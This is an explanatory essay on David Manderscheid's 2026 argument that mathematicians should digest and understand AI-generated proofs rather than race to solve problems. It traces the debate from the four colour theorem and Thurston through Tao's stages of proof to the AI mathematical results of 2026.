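# David Manderscheid's essay on digesting AI proofs, and the case for understanding over solving in mathematics

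## What Manderscheid argued in November 2026

David Manderscheid is an American mathematician at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, where he has also been provost, the university's chief academic officer. In November 2026 he published an essay in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. He argued that mathematics faces an existential crisis, and that mathematicians should adapt by digesting and understanding results that artificial intelligence (AI) produces, instead of racing to solve problems themselves.

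This account of the essay is limited to that thesis, without guesses about his reasons or about whether he had a particular AI result in mind. The arguments for and against his advice that follow are attributed to the people who made them.

The essay came late in a year when AI systems had settled several questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, which was settled on 20 November. Talk of an existential threat was already common. Science Friday's *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026), a March radio segment with the mathematicians Emily Riehl and Daniel Litt, started from the premise that some experts saw AI as such a threat. In early August a group of leading mathematicians met at the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, to discuss what would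 be left for human experts to do. In a Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried, Litt said he saw a chance of a world with no high-quality mathematics research, in which "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost".

In September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote an open letter asking its president, Paul Nurse, to declare an AI "emergency". The response was a conference. Luckhurst (2026) observed in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* that this may not have been what they were hoping for.

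People who use the word "existential" fear different things. Some worry that mathematicians may lose their jobs if AI can solve the hardest problems. Litt's fear is about knowledge, and it could come true even if every mathematician kept a salary. Advice to digest AI's results most directly addresses Litt's fear, because people who work through proofs maintain their expertise, but it leaves open whether anyone would pay them to do it.

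Some writers share Manderscheid's regard for understanding but reject his diagnosis. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share, follow and gain insight from. In their view, the AI proofs have not done this, so mathematics is not under threat. This disagreement affects how one reads Manderscheid's advice. If De Toffoli and Duede are right, people who digest an AI's output are doing the main part of proving, which the machine left undone; otherwise, the machine has finished the proof, and digesting it is a different job that mathematicians must learn to value. The three University of Vienna mathematicians who spoke to Schmitt (2026), in *Macht KI bald Mathematik ohne Menschen?* ("Will AI soon do mathematics without people?"), took a position closer to Manderscheid's. They agreed that the field had changed for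 good and that there is more to it than solving problems.

### An administrator's view of the profession

Manderscheid grew up around Michigan State, where his father was a professor of agricultural economics and his mother was the mathematics librarian, he recalls on his personal web page. He took his first degree there and his doctorate at Yale.

He then rose through the faculty ranks at the University of Iowa and chaired a department there, before becoming dean of arts and sciences at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, according to his speaker's biography for the conference Understanding Interventions. In July 2013 he moved to Ohio State as executive dean of arts and sciences. Ohio State's *From the Provost* (2018), which announced his departure for Tennessee, credited his time there with new interdisciplinary majors in data analytics and moving image production. He became Tennessee's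 provost on 1 July 2018. Later, on leave from Tennessee, he directed the Division of Mathematical Sciences at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government agency that funds much of the country's basic research.

Manderscheid has held four of the offices that hire, promote and fund mathematicians. Chairs and deans decide which posts to fill, provosts rule on tenure cases, and American mathematicians send their grant proposals to the NSF division. Such offices have long rewarded people for proving hard results first, so he knows what he is asking mathematicians to give up when he tells them to stop racing. He also has less to lose than they do. A doctoral student who spends two years explaining a machine's proof risks missing out on the kind of career he has already had.

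The NSF also has a direct interest in the subject. In autumn 2025 it launched the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics to help mathematicians take up new reasoning technologies, many of them based on AI. Avigad (2026) notes in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* that the launch went ahead in a year when all the sister institutes were losing money. In that essay, from March, he anticipates part of Manderscheid's message by urging mathematicians to keep up with the technology, think about how it will disrupt their practice, and respond.

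### Conjectures, proofs and Lean

Much of the argument over AI and mathematics turns on a few terms that outsiders often run together.

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that people believe but have not yet proved or refuted. Conjectures often start from examples. You might notice that 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16, try a few more pairs, and conjecture that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. But no number of examples can prove a statement about infinitely many numbers. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is not prime because it equals 41 × 41.

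A proof is an argument that covers every case at once. Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and symbols for other mathematicians, and leave out whatever they expect the reader to fill in. De Toffoli and Duede describe the typical proof as incomplete, full of tacit assumptions, and fairly often containing small mistakes. Such proofs still work because readers know the background and can repair the gaps.

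A formal proof has no gaps to repair. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the definition that he credits to the German mathematician David Hilbert, about a century ago. A proof is a finite list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each statement Aᵢ must pass one of two tests:

- it belongs to a set of axioms that everyone has fixed in advance; or
- some statement Aⱼ appears earlier in the list, and so does the statement "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ".

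The list proves its last line. The second test allows only lines that follow from earlier ones. For example, once a list contains "7 is odd" and "if 7 is odd, then 7 + 1 is even", the test allows "7 + 1 is even" as a later line.

Under this definition, checking a proof is clerical work. For each line, you either look it up among the axioms or find the two earlier lines that justify it. This takes patience but no mathematical talent, so a computer can do it. Finding a proof is much harder. A computer could in principle generate every possible list, shortest first, and check each one until it reached a proof, if one existed. But the number of lists grows so quickly with their length that the search would run out of time long before it got to anything interesting. People have found proofs by having ideas about where to look, and AI systems now do this too.

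Lean is the programming language and proof checker that people and AI systems used to write most of the formal proofs of 2026. Its internal rules differ from Hilbert's list, but the principle is the same. A small core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated axioms and rules. Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even.

```lean
theorem odd_plus_odd (a b : Int)
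    (ha : ∃ j : Int, a = 2*j + 1)
    (hb : ∃ k : Int, b = 2*k + 1) :
    ∃ m : Int, a + b = 2*m := by
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨j + k + 1, by omega⟩
```

The first four lines state the theorem. The symbol ∃ means "there is", so the second line means that a equals 2j + 1 for some whole number j, which makes a odd. The third line means the same for b, and the fourth means that a + b is even, or twice some whole number m. The last three lines are the proof. The first two name j and k, and the last gives j + k + 1 as the number m and leaves the remaining arithmetic to a routine called omega. Omega has to produce its own proof of that arithmetic, which Lean's core program also checks.

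Lean checks the statement somebody typed, which may differ from the one they meant. If the writer had typed 2\*j instead of 2\*j + 1 in both assumptions and adjusted the last line to match, Lean would have accepted the result. The theorem would be true, but it would be about even numbers while its name referred to odd ones. So a person still has to read the opening lines and confirm that they express the intended claim.

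An AI proof, one that an AI system found wholly or mostly by itself, can be either a prose proof or a formal one. Avigad wrote in March that AI could already prove research-level theorems both formally and informally. Experts have to read a prose proof to verify it, meaning to establish that it is correct, while a proof checker can verify a formal one.

### Finding, verifying and digesting

A computer might return this proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even. Every odd number ends in 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers you add. That leaves 25 combinations, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, and in every one the sum ends in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Any number with such an ending is even, so the sum is even.

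Finding this proof took the idea of looking at last digits. Verifying it takes a few minutes, since you only have to work out 25 small sums and check two facts about digits. The proof is correct, but someone who has verified it may still have no good explanation of why the statement holds. All 25 cases came out even, and nothing in the proof shows that this was more than luck.

Digesting starts with that question. Look at the cases again and you notice that each odd digit is an even number plus one, and that the two spare ones always add up to two. Once you see this, you can drop the digits. They were never the reason anyway, because the digit argument fails as soon as you write numbers differently: in base five the number six is "11", which ends in an odd digit, and six is as even as ever. What survives is a shorter proof. If a = 2j + 1 and b = 2k + 1, then

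a + b = 2j + 2k + 2 = 2(j + k + 1).

A child can follow the same proof with pebbles by laying out each odd number in pairs, with one pebble left over. The two leftover pebbles then make a pair.

The idea of leftovers also works where the table of 25 sums doesn't help. A number that leaves 1 when divided by 3, plus a number that leaves 2, is always divisible by 3, since the leftovers again fill a group. Adding up an odd count of odd numbers always gives an odd total, because one leftover never finds a partner. If all the guests at a party say how many hands they shook, the sum of their answers is even, because two people count each handshake. So the number of guests who shook an odd number of hands must also be even, since an odd count of odd numbers would make the total odd. Mathematicians use this result, the handshaking lemma, throughout the study of networks, and nobody would have found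 it by looking at last digits.

Digesting a proof means working through it until people can explain why it holds, simplify it, connect it to other results and reuse its ideas. An AI system may help with any of this, for example by drafting an explanation, but the proof is digested only when people understand it.

Until recently, finding, verifying and digesting a proof usually went together. Whoever found a proof had normally understood much of it, and colleagues learned something by reading it to verify it. A mathematician who won the race to a proof had therefore done some of the digesting without setting out to. When an AI system finds a proof and Lean verifies it, the result can be certain before anyone understands the argument. Somebody then has to choose to digest the proof, as Manderscheid advises.

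Brune and van Erven (2026) also used the word "digesting" that month, in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for the Netherlands dated 27 November. They list "digesting and explaining results" among the goals that become central when AI makes correct proofs plentiful, a period the mathematician Terence Tao calls proof abundance. The list also includes exploring what lies around a theorem, building shared libraries of formal proofs, and collaborating on a scale that was not possible before.

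The odd-number example is misleading in its size. Its Lean proof is seven lines long, and anyone who learns the notation can read it in a few minutes. The Lean archive for the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, according to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026). Reading it at one line per second without stopping would take more than six months.

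## The case for understanding over solving, from 1976 to summer 2026

In 1976, fifty years before Manderscheid's essay, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof of the four colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border match, though countries that touch only at a point may share a colour. Mathematicians argued about the proof, which a computer had checked and nobody could follow from start to finish.

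### The four colour theorem

Appel and Haken argued by contradiction. Suppose some maps need a fifth colour, and take one with as few countries as possible, so that four colours are enough for any map with fewer countries. If a country in this map has three neighbours, we can merge it into one of them, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back. Its neighbours use at most three colours, so one is left for it. The map therefore doesn't need a fifth colour, which contradicts our assumption.

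In the general definition given by East Tennessee State University's *The Four-Color Theorem*, a piece of a map is reducible if you can extend any four-colouring of the rest to the whole map, recolouring some countries where necessary. A smallest map needing more than four colours can't contain a reducible piece. Countries with two, three or four neighbours are all reducible, and every map has at least one country with five neighbours or fewer. So if a country with five neighbours were reducible too, the theorem would follow. Alfred Kempe thought he had shown this in 1879, but Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890.

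Appel and Haken replaced the lone five-neighbour country with a long list of larger clusters, called configurations. Every map had to contain at least one configuration from the list, and every configuration on the list had to be reducible, meaning that a smallest bad map couldn't contain it. Together, these properties would prove that no bad map exists.

The first property comes from a counting argument. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at every corner, counting the area outside as a country. Give each country with k neighbours a "charge" of 6 − k. Write V for the number of corners, E for borders and F for countries. Euler's formula gives V − E + F = 2. Three borders meet at each corner and each border has two ends, so 3V = 2E. Each border also has a country on either side, so the neighbour counts add up to 2E. The total charge is therefore

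6F − 2E = 6F − 6E + 4E = 6F − 6E + 6V = 6(V − E + F) = 12.

The next step is to move charge between countries by fixed rules, which can't change the total. *The Four Color Theorem* (Lipton, 2009) explains that the trick is to choose rules that would leave the map with negative charge if it contained no configuration from the list. Since the total is 12, the map must contain at least one.

Checking the second property, reducibility, required the computer. To show that a configuration is reducible, you have to deal with every colouring of the ring of countries around it. A ring of 14 countries has 3¹⁴ + 3 = 4,782,972 four-colourings, or about 199,000 if you ignore which colour is which. Cook, in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, puts the number of configurations at 1,834. Lipton points out that a person could hardly check even one, so the number of configurations was never the obstacle.

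Many mathematicians disliked the result. *Four Color Map Problem* (2000), an article for Canadian mathematics teachers, records two complaints. Critics suspected that a counterexample might still turn up, and said they had seen a program and the output of an "experiment" instead of a proof. The other complaint was that the proof was not simple, beautiful or elegant.

Mathematicians have since dealt with the doubt. Klowden and Tao's *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) lists the habits they developed for computer-assisted proofs, including publishing code that others can rerun and confining the computation to clearly stated steps. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof of the four colour theorem in Coq, a proof checker older than Lean. But the other complaint remains. Cook wrote in September 2026 that everyone accepts the theorem, but that no proof has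 yet let a reader see why four colours suffice.

This history supports the idea that verifying a proof differs from understanding it, because fifty years of better verification did little for understanding. It also poses a problem for anyone who recommends digesting proofs, because there may be no better explanation to find. Mathematicians have shortened Appel and Haken's proof, but the shorter version still relies on a computer to check a long list of cases.

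### Thurston and the field he emptied

William Thurston was an American geometer who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 1982. The writers of 2026 keep returning to his 1994 essay, *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He wrote that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof had little to do with doubt and reflected a desire for human understanding. The teachers' article suggests that he underrated the doubt, but he was right that the complaint about understanding would last.

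Thurston was also defending himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had published an article on speculation in mathematics that used his work as an example of a grand insight without a full published proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget this.

Thurston starts by asking, "How do mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics?" He prefers this to asking how mathematicians prove theorems, which assumes that progress consists of proving theorems. He compares this common view to the mistake of a computer novice who prints out the first 10,000 primes, then realizes that they really wanted to understand something, not to have the list.

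Thurston's main example of understanding is the derivative, the basic idea of calculus. You can think of it as the slope of a tangent line, the speed at an instant, a rule for manipulating symbols, or what you see when you look at a curve under stronger and stronger microscopes. He gives seven versions and says the list never needs to end. He describes them as different ways of thinking about one thing, and says the differences start to disappear once you write down precise definitions. He remembers meeting each version as something new and spending effort "digesting and practicing with each". Thurston was thus using Manderscheid's word in 1994, though for a concept rather than somebody else's proof.

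He then says that one specialist can often explain a new result to another in minutes, while the same proof takes an hour as a talk and hours or days to read as a paper of 15 or 20 pages. In person people draw, gesture and ask questions, and much of what they know about a subject never gets into the papers. If this is right, a machine's proof is at a disadvantage even when it is written up well, because there may be nobody who can explain it quickly in person.

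The best evidence in Thurston's essay comes from his own career. As a graduate student he entered the then fashionable field of foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers, a bit like the pages of a book. He proved a string of dramatic theorems, including one that settles which spaces admit a foliation, and published the most important ones in what he calls respectable papers. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised each other to stay away because Thurston was cleaning it out, and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it.

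He blamed two things rather than a lack of good questions in the field. First, his papers assumed background that few readers had and explained little of it, so newcomers found the proofs very hard to learn. Second, other people had little to gain from working in the field. They wanted to understand the subject for themselves, and they also needed what he calls theorem-credits, the recognition that mathematicians get for proving things, but he was taking most of those.

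A few years later he turned to three-dimensional manifolds, spaces that look like ordinary space close up but can be connected in strange ways overall. He conjectured that every such space can be cut into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries. He proved this, which became known as the geometrization conjecture, for a large class of spaces named after the same Wolfgang Haken. This time he was slow to publish proofs of everything he knew how to prove, and put his effort into teaching people how he thought. He sent course notes every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. People worked through the notes in seminars and wrote back that they were beautiful and that one section had taken three weeks.

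He also found that the time needed to explain a proof depends on the audience. At a summer workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour's lecture to explain them to analysts. For other parts it was the reverse, and some parts nobody there could have followed within an hour. By 1994 many mathematicians had the necessary background, others had published proofs of his theorem, and the field was thriving. He concluded that mathematicians had mostly needed his ways of thinking rather than his proof. He also expected the full conjecture to need different methods, and Grigori Perelman used different methods to prove it in 2002 and 2003.

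Thurston's evidence is his own recollection of two fields. They differed in more than his behaviour, and he was much better known by the time he worked in the second. He admits that colleagues accepted his theorem partly because they believed in him, and that he no longer felt much need to compete for credit. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn made the related point that Thurston might get by on informal channels, but he was a mathematician of extraordinary power and should be careful about extrapolating to what others need. They also took him to want less emphasis on rigour, but he had said in his essay that he was not advocating any weakening of the standard of proof, and he thought that formalizing mathematics by computer was very worthwhile.

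The foliations story is more useful as a warning about incentives than as proof that understanding is the goal. People left the field while there was still plenty to digest, because the theorems were hard to learn and someone else had the credit for them. Advising mathematicians to digest AI output means asking them to stay in a field like that one.

### Three arguments from early 2026

In Thurston's stories, somebody always understood the proof, even if he was the only one. By early 2026, AI systems were proving research-level results that perhaps nobody understood, and several writers tried to predict the consequences.

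In February Daniel Litt, the Toronto mathematician who later warned that human expertise could be lost, published an essay prompted by First Proof, a test of AI on unpublished research questions. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes the essay's central thought experiment, in which superintelligent AIs have filled a library with every possible proof. Mathematicians can read any volume but can never produce a new proof. Litt thought they would be "unbelievably excited" and would get straight to work. He told the magazine that his own job wouldn't change, because "the job now is to try to understand things".

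The thought experiment removes solving completely to test whether mathematicians would have anything left to do. Litt's answer convincingly describes what he and many colleagues enjoy, but it doesn't cover who would pay them. It also assumes that readers could find the good volumes in a library that has, for every number n, a volume proving that n + 1 is bigger than n, and that there would still be people able to read them. Mathematicians have so far learned to follow hard proofs largely by struggling with problems of their own, and students who grew up with the library would have less reason to struggle.

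Klowden and Tao's paper followed in March. Tanya Klowden studies art, and Tao is a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles. They start by claiming that AI has separated the finished form of intellectual work from the thinking that used to go into it. Experienced mathematicians, they say, judge a proof by its "smell" before they check the details. Citing Thurston, they count a sense of insight as part of a good smell, meaning that the reader can tell which step resolved the main difficulty, what was new and what was routine. The smell also helps mathematicians judge whether the proof is right. If an argument has a clear strategy, a misplaced sign is probably repairable.

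An AI trained only for formal correctness could produce what Klowden and Tao call "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but teach very little. They point to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system whose solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad were formally correct but contained redundant or inexplicable steps.

Klowden and Tao also worry about which results people will bother to prove. When a proof took months of work, mathematicians chose questions they found interesting, and most never had to spell out what "interesting" meant. When proofs take little work, mathematicians no longer have to be so selective. Klowden and Tao fear a flood of papers that are correct and new but build nobody's intuition, including their authors'.

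They expect mathematicians to respond by giving more attention to the parts of the subject that are hard to check automatically, such as why a question is worth asking and how someone found the answer. They compare this to chess, which people still enjoy and study decades after computers became unbeatable. They can't show that these parts will remain human work. They argue that machines learn best where a computer can score the answer, and that mathematicians rarely publish their false starts, which leaves little to train on, but both could change. They recognize this danger and warn against defending human thought with an ever-shrinking list of things AI can't do yet. They wrote in the same paper, eight months before the Riemann hypothesis was settled, that deep conjectures were still out of reach of a fully autonomous AI.

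David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, argued in April in *The fall of the theorem economy* that mathematicians privately care most about concepts but publicly reward only theorems. His first example is his own work. Finding the right definitions was the hard part of one of his best theorems, and the proof was then easy. He never submitted the paper on it to a journal, but he used one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and that made his reputation. He calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" on the David who wrote the definitions.

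Bessis describes the profession's rules as an honour code under which definitions earn no credit, exposition counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He quotes the English mathematician G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds". Bessis grants that the code was useful. Proofs are much easier to judge fairly than concepts, so the code limited favouritism. It also rewarded new concepts indirectly, because people could hardly ever prove a hard theorem without inventing some. AI breaks that connection, because a system can now get credit for a theorem without producing anything that people can use.

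His example is a startup, Math Inc, which produced about 200,000 lines of Lean verifying Maryna Viazovska's prizewinning work on sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions. Other people had been working on the same formalization for years. The company took the credit for finishing first, which left none for anyone who wanted to make its code general and reusable. It played the same role here that Thurston had played in foliations. Patrick Massot, an expert on formalization, advised young people to choose less shiny projects.

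Bessis also imagined an AI lab producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, though he didn't expect exactly that. It took seven months, and the Lean archive is more than eight times as long as he imagined.

Bessis's argument is weakest on measurement. He says the real value of mathematics is intangible and that the honour code existed for this reason, so he has no comparable test to replace it. He admits that saying mathematics is about comprehension now sounds like "an all-too-convenient excuse". His evidence is mostly personal, and a mathematics professor who commented on the essay did not recognise the honour code among colleagues. A reply on the forum LessWrong, also headed *The fall of the theorem economy*, objects that superhuman AI, if it arrives, could easily rewrite its unreadable proofs for people, so the problem may not last. Bessis agrees that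 machines will probably learn to do this but says nobody knows when.

### Tao's congress talk

Tao developed these ideas into a fuller argument over the summer. In May he spoke at Stanford about three stages in the life of a proof. *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, an account of the event by a student, Panidapu, lists them as generation, verification and digestion. In July Tao gave a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. The written version from August, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), describes five stages instead of three.

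He asks his audience to assume, whether or not they like or believe it, that AI will soon manage a reasonable share of research tasks at a reasonable cost, and then to ask what mathematicians want. They want to solve problems, but also to build theories, train students, keep a community going and make beautiful things. In the past, these goals advanced together. Someone solved a hard problem with a new technique, others took up the technique, students learned it, and it ended up in textbooks. The profession could therefore measure its progress by solved problems and trust that the rest would follow.

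Here Tao brings in Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. He argues that AI is especially likely to trigger it because AI systems are good at producing output that looks right, whether or not it is, and because AI companies make money from achievements they can quote.

He then starts from the goal of solving problems and revises it step by step. If you only want as many solutions as possible, you get many wrong ones, like the amateur proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians receive by email. So you also ask for verification, but then you may get long proofs that are certainly correct and that nobody understands, including the people who prompted the AI. You therefore ask for clear exposition too.

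Exposition can also fail by making a proof too smooth. When people write proofs, they usually leave signs of the hard parts, such as an apologetic remark or a lemma (a smaller result on the way to the main one) stated with unusual care. Readers learn from these where to slow down. As a young man, Tao struggled through papers by Jean Bourgain that frustrated him badly, and by doing so he came to understand how Bourgain thought. AI that polishes every step equally would remove the signs of difficulty.

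Tao adds a fourth requirement, that other mathematicians accept the result and build it into their own work, which normally happens through refereeing and publication. The last is canonicalization, in which people restate the result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one, and teach it to the next generation. He thinks this stage is the slowest, the most valuable, and the hardest for AI to speed up. It also produced the theories that developers used to train the AI systems.

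Mathematicians built their journals, prizes and hiring rules when correct proofs of hard results were rare, a period Tao calls proof scarcity. Under proof abundance, he expects proofs to arrive faster than people can verify them, verified proofs faster than people can write them up, and papers faster than referees can read them. He calls this backlog proof indigestion. Some of it was already visible on a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems, which held dozens of AI proofs. No expert had yet checked and vouched for a substantial number of them, and in several cases the people who submitted them said they weren't qualified to do so.

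He concludes that the profession should put less emphasis on generating proofs, especially on being first, and more on digesting them. By digesting he means everything from exposition to canonicalization. His rule of thumb is that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it. He considers a proof that nobody can explain incomplete, even if Lean has verified it.

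Tao's argument assumes that AI will be able to do much of research, but that assumption is not enough on its own. He also relies on the later stages staying slow and human. He concedes that exposition will improve a good deal, but expects canonicalization to remain slow because it needs broad agreement among people. That explains why people would have to approve a new textbook treatment, but an AI could still draft it. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress and was about to join Google DeepMind temporarily, expected more from AI. According to Plus (2026), he predicted that within a few years it would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs.

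Tao's stages also leave out the choice of question. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) observes that the stages begin only once somebody has a claim to prove. Bessis and Thurston both thought that much of the value lay in choosing the question. Tao himself says that problem solving is only a case study and that theory building needs its own analysis.

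### What mathematicians already agreed on

On 26 July, during the week of the congress, a panel in Philadelphia discussed what mathematics is for. Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math For in the Age of AI?* (2026) has the recording. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, said that human understanding is "what we have always valued" and that the profession had been using proxies for it. Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, questioned whether proof was the central activity and said his own work felt more like storytelling. When an audience member asked whether AI would bring more respect for exposition and teaching, Venkatesh said yes, and Vakil added that all three panellists would have pushed for that before AI.

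Prominent mathematicians had agreed on much of Manderscheid's advice months before he gave it. They held that a proof can be correct without anyone understanding it, that counting theorems had been a proxy for something else, and that explaining other people's results deserved more credit than it got. Tao had also asked for less racing. Thurston had taken much of this position in 1994, and the profession admired it for three decades but did not change how it hired.

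The agreement came mostly from people with secure careers. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), which surveys mathematicians' public statements on AI, says it chose its examples deliberately, so they can't be read as a poll. Panidapu, writing as a student, quotes a friend's view that "theorems are currency", and adds that you still need hard results to establish yourself.

These mathematicians did not agree to give up solving, either. The last version of Tao's goal still begins with solving unsolved problems. On the panel, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that what he liked most about a recent AI result on one of Erdős's problems was that, a week later, people used its ideas to settle a different problem themselves.

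## The AI proofs of 2026 and what checking them established

In early June 2026, a jury of specialists could still read and grade everything that four AI systems had written about ten test questions. By the end of November, there was a correct proof of the best-known open problem in mathematics, but nobody had read it in full.

### First Proof, February and June

The test was First Proof, which had prompted Litt's essay about the library. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley, Rachel Ward of the University of Texas at Austin and Lauren Williams of Harvard led it. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Tamara Kolda explains that she and the rest of the team drew the first round's ten questions from their own research in several fields.

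In that round, in February, AI companies ran their own systems. OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems. After hearing from experts, it said that at least five were probably right and that one it had been confident about was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much the AI had done without its handlers' guidance.

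For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves on ten new problems. Referees read the solutions without knowing which system had produced them. They gave each solution one of the four grades listed in Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026): essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, requiring major revisions, or rejected. Nature described the round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

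*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) contains the problems, the solutions and the referees' reports. The best single system got six or seven of the ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. The work was good but unreliable, so someone had to read all 40 solutions, counting one per system for each problem, to find out which parts were good.

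Outside such tests, companies chose their own problems and didn't have to report their failures. Epoch AI, a research group that runs mathematics benchmarks, lists three announcements of this kind from the middle of the year. The first, on 20 May, was the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, and the second was about the Jacobian conjecture.

### A counterexample in July

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about undoing polynomial maps. The one-variable case is easy. If the derivative of a polynomial f is the same nonzero number everywhere, then f(x) = ax + b, and you can undo it with another polynomial, (y − b)/a. With several variables, the Jacobian determinant replaces the derivative and measures how much the map stretches small volumes near each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has determinant 1 everywhere, and you can undo it by sending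 (u, v) to (u, v − u²). The conjecture was that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant.

On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample to the conjecture, a map in three variables. He used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, and credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. The example also refutes the conjecture for any larger number of variables, since you can add variables that the map leaves unchanged, but it doesn't settle the two-variable case.

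Almost anyone who knows some calculus can check a counterexample like this. You work out nine derivatives, combine them into the determinant, and check that every term containing a variable cancels. Then you show that the map has no inverse, for instance by finding two points that it sends to the same place. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that when the London mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up the next morning, he found that others had already verified the result. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it in the proof checker Isabelle and noted that checks in Lean, another proof checker, had appeared within a day.

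Readers were still keeping up in July because the answer was short. But it does not show why the conjecture fails in three variables, or how anyone would have thought of that map.

The pace increased in August. At the start of the month, OpenAI published ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 in computation at the rates OpenAI charges for its Sol model. People then turned the arguments into manuscripts with help from the same model, which also formalized each argument in Lean. On 10 August, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had attempted the Riemann hypothesis and failed. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), the attempt did improve a known lower bound on the share of the relevant zeros that behave as the hypothesis predicts.

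### Formal proofs become cheap

Checking in Lean could keep pace with this output only because AI had also learned to write Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) illustrates the change. A formal version of Thomas Hales's own proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack equal spheres, took people about 20 work-years and ran to 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that AI had written in 11 days. By comparison, Mathlib, the shared library that most Lean proofs build on, has about 2.5 million lines from more than 700 contributors.

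The Fermat code followed an existing proof, using a 1995 exposition of the argument that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor had completed. Number theorists had studied that argument for three decades. Buzzard had been formalizing a more modern version himself and conceded defeat in *FLT* (2026), on his blog Xena.

### Navier–Stokes, with a force and without

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid flows. For a fluid that can't be compressed, with velocity u and pressure p, they are

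∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, and div u = 0.

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a bit of fluid as it moves along. The terms on the right are, in order, friction, pressure and f, which is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. The ν in the friction term measures how viscous the fluid is. The second equation means that the fluid doesn't compress. If you start with a smooth flow and a smooth force, does the flow stay smooth for ever, or can the speed somewhere become infinite after a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup?

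The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In the official version, a proof that flows stay smooth only has to cover fluids with no outside force, while a proof that they can break down may use any smooth force. Four results in 2026 came close to this question or answered it, and they differ in the equations and in the force.

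| Announced | By | Equations in three dimensions | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster | Euler (Navier–Stokes without friction) | smooth |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes, in unbounded space | smooth |
| 20 November | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu | Euler | none |
| 20 November | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Navier–Stokes | none |

All four results show blowup and have Lean proofs. OpenAI's result of 8 September settled the Millennium problem by the second route, with a force. The November result is stronger in the same setting, because zero force is a smooth force, and it also shows that a fluid with no external force does not always stay smooth. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) does not specify whether the fluid fills all of space or repeats periodically,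 two cases that the official problem lists separately.

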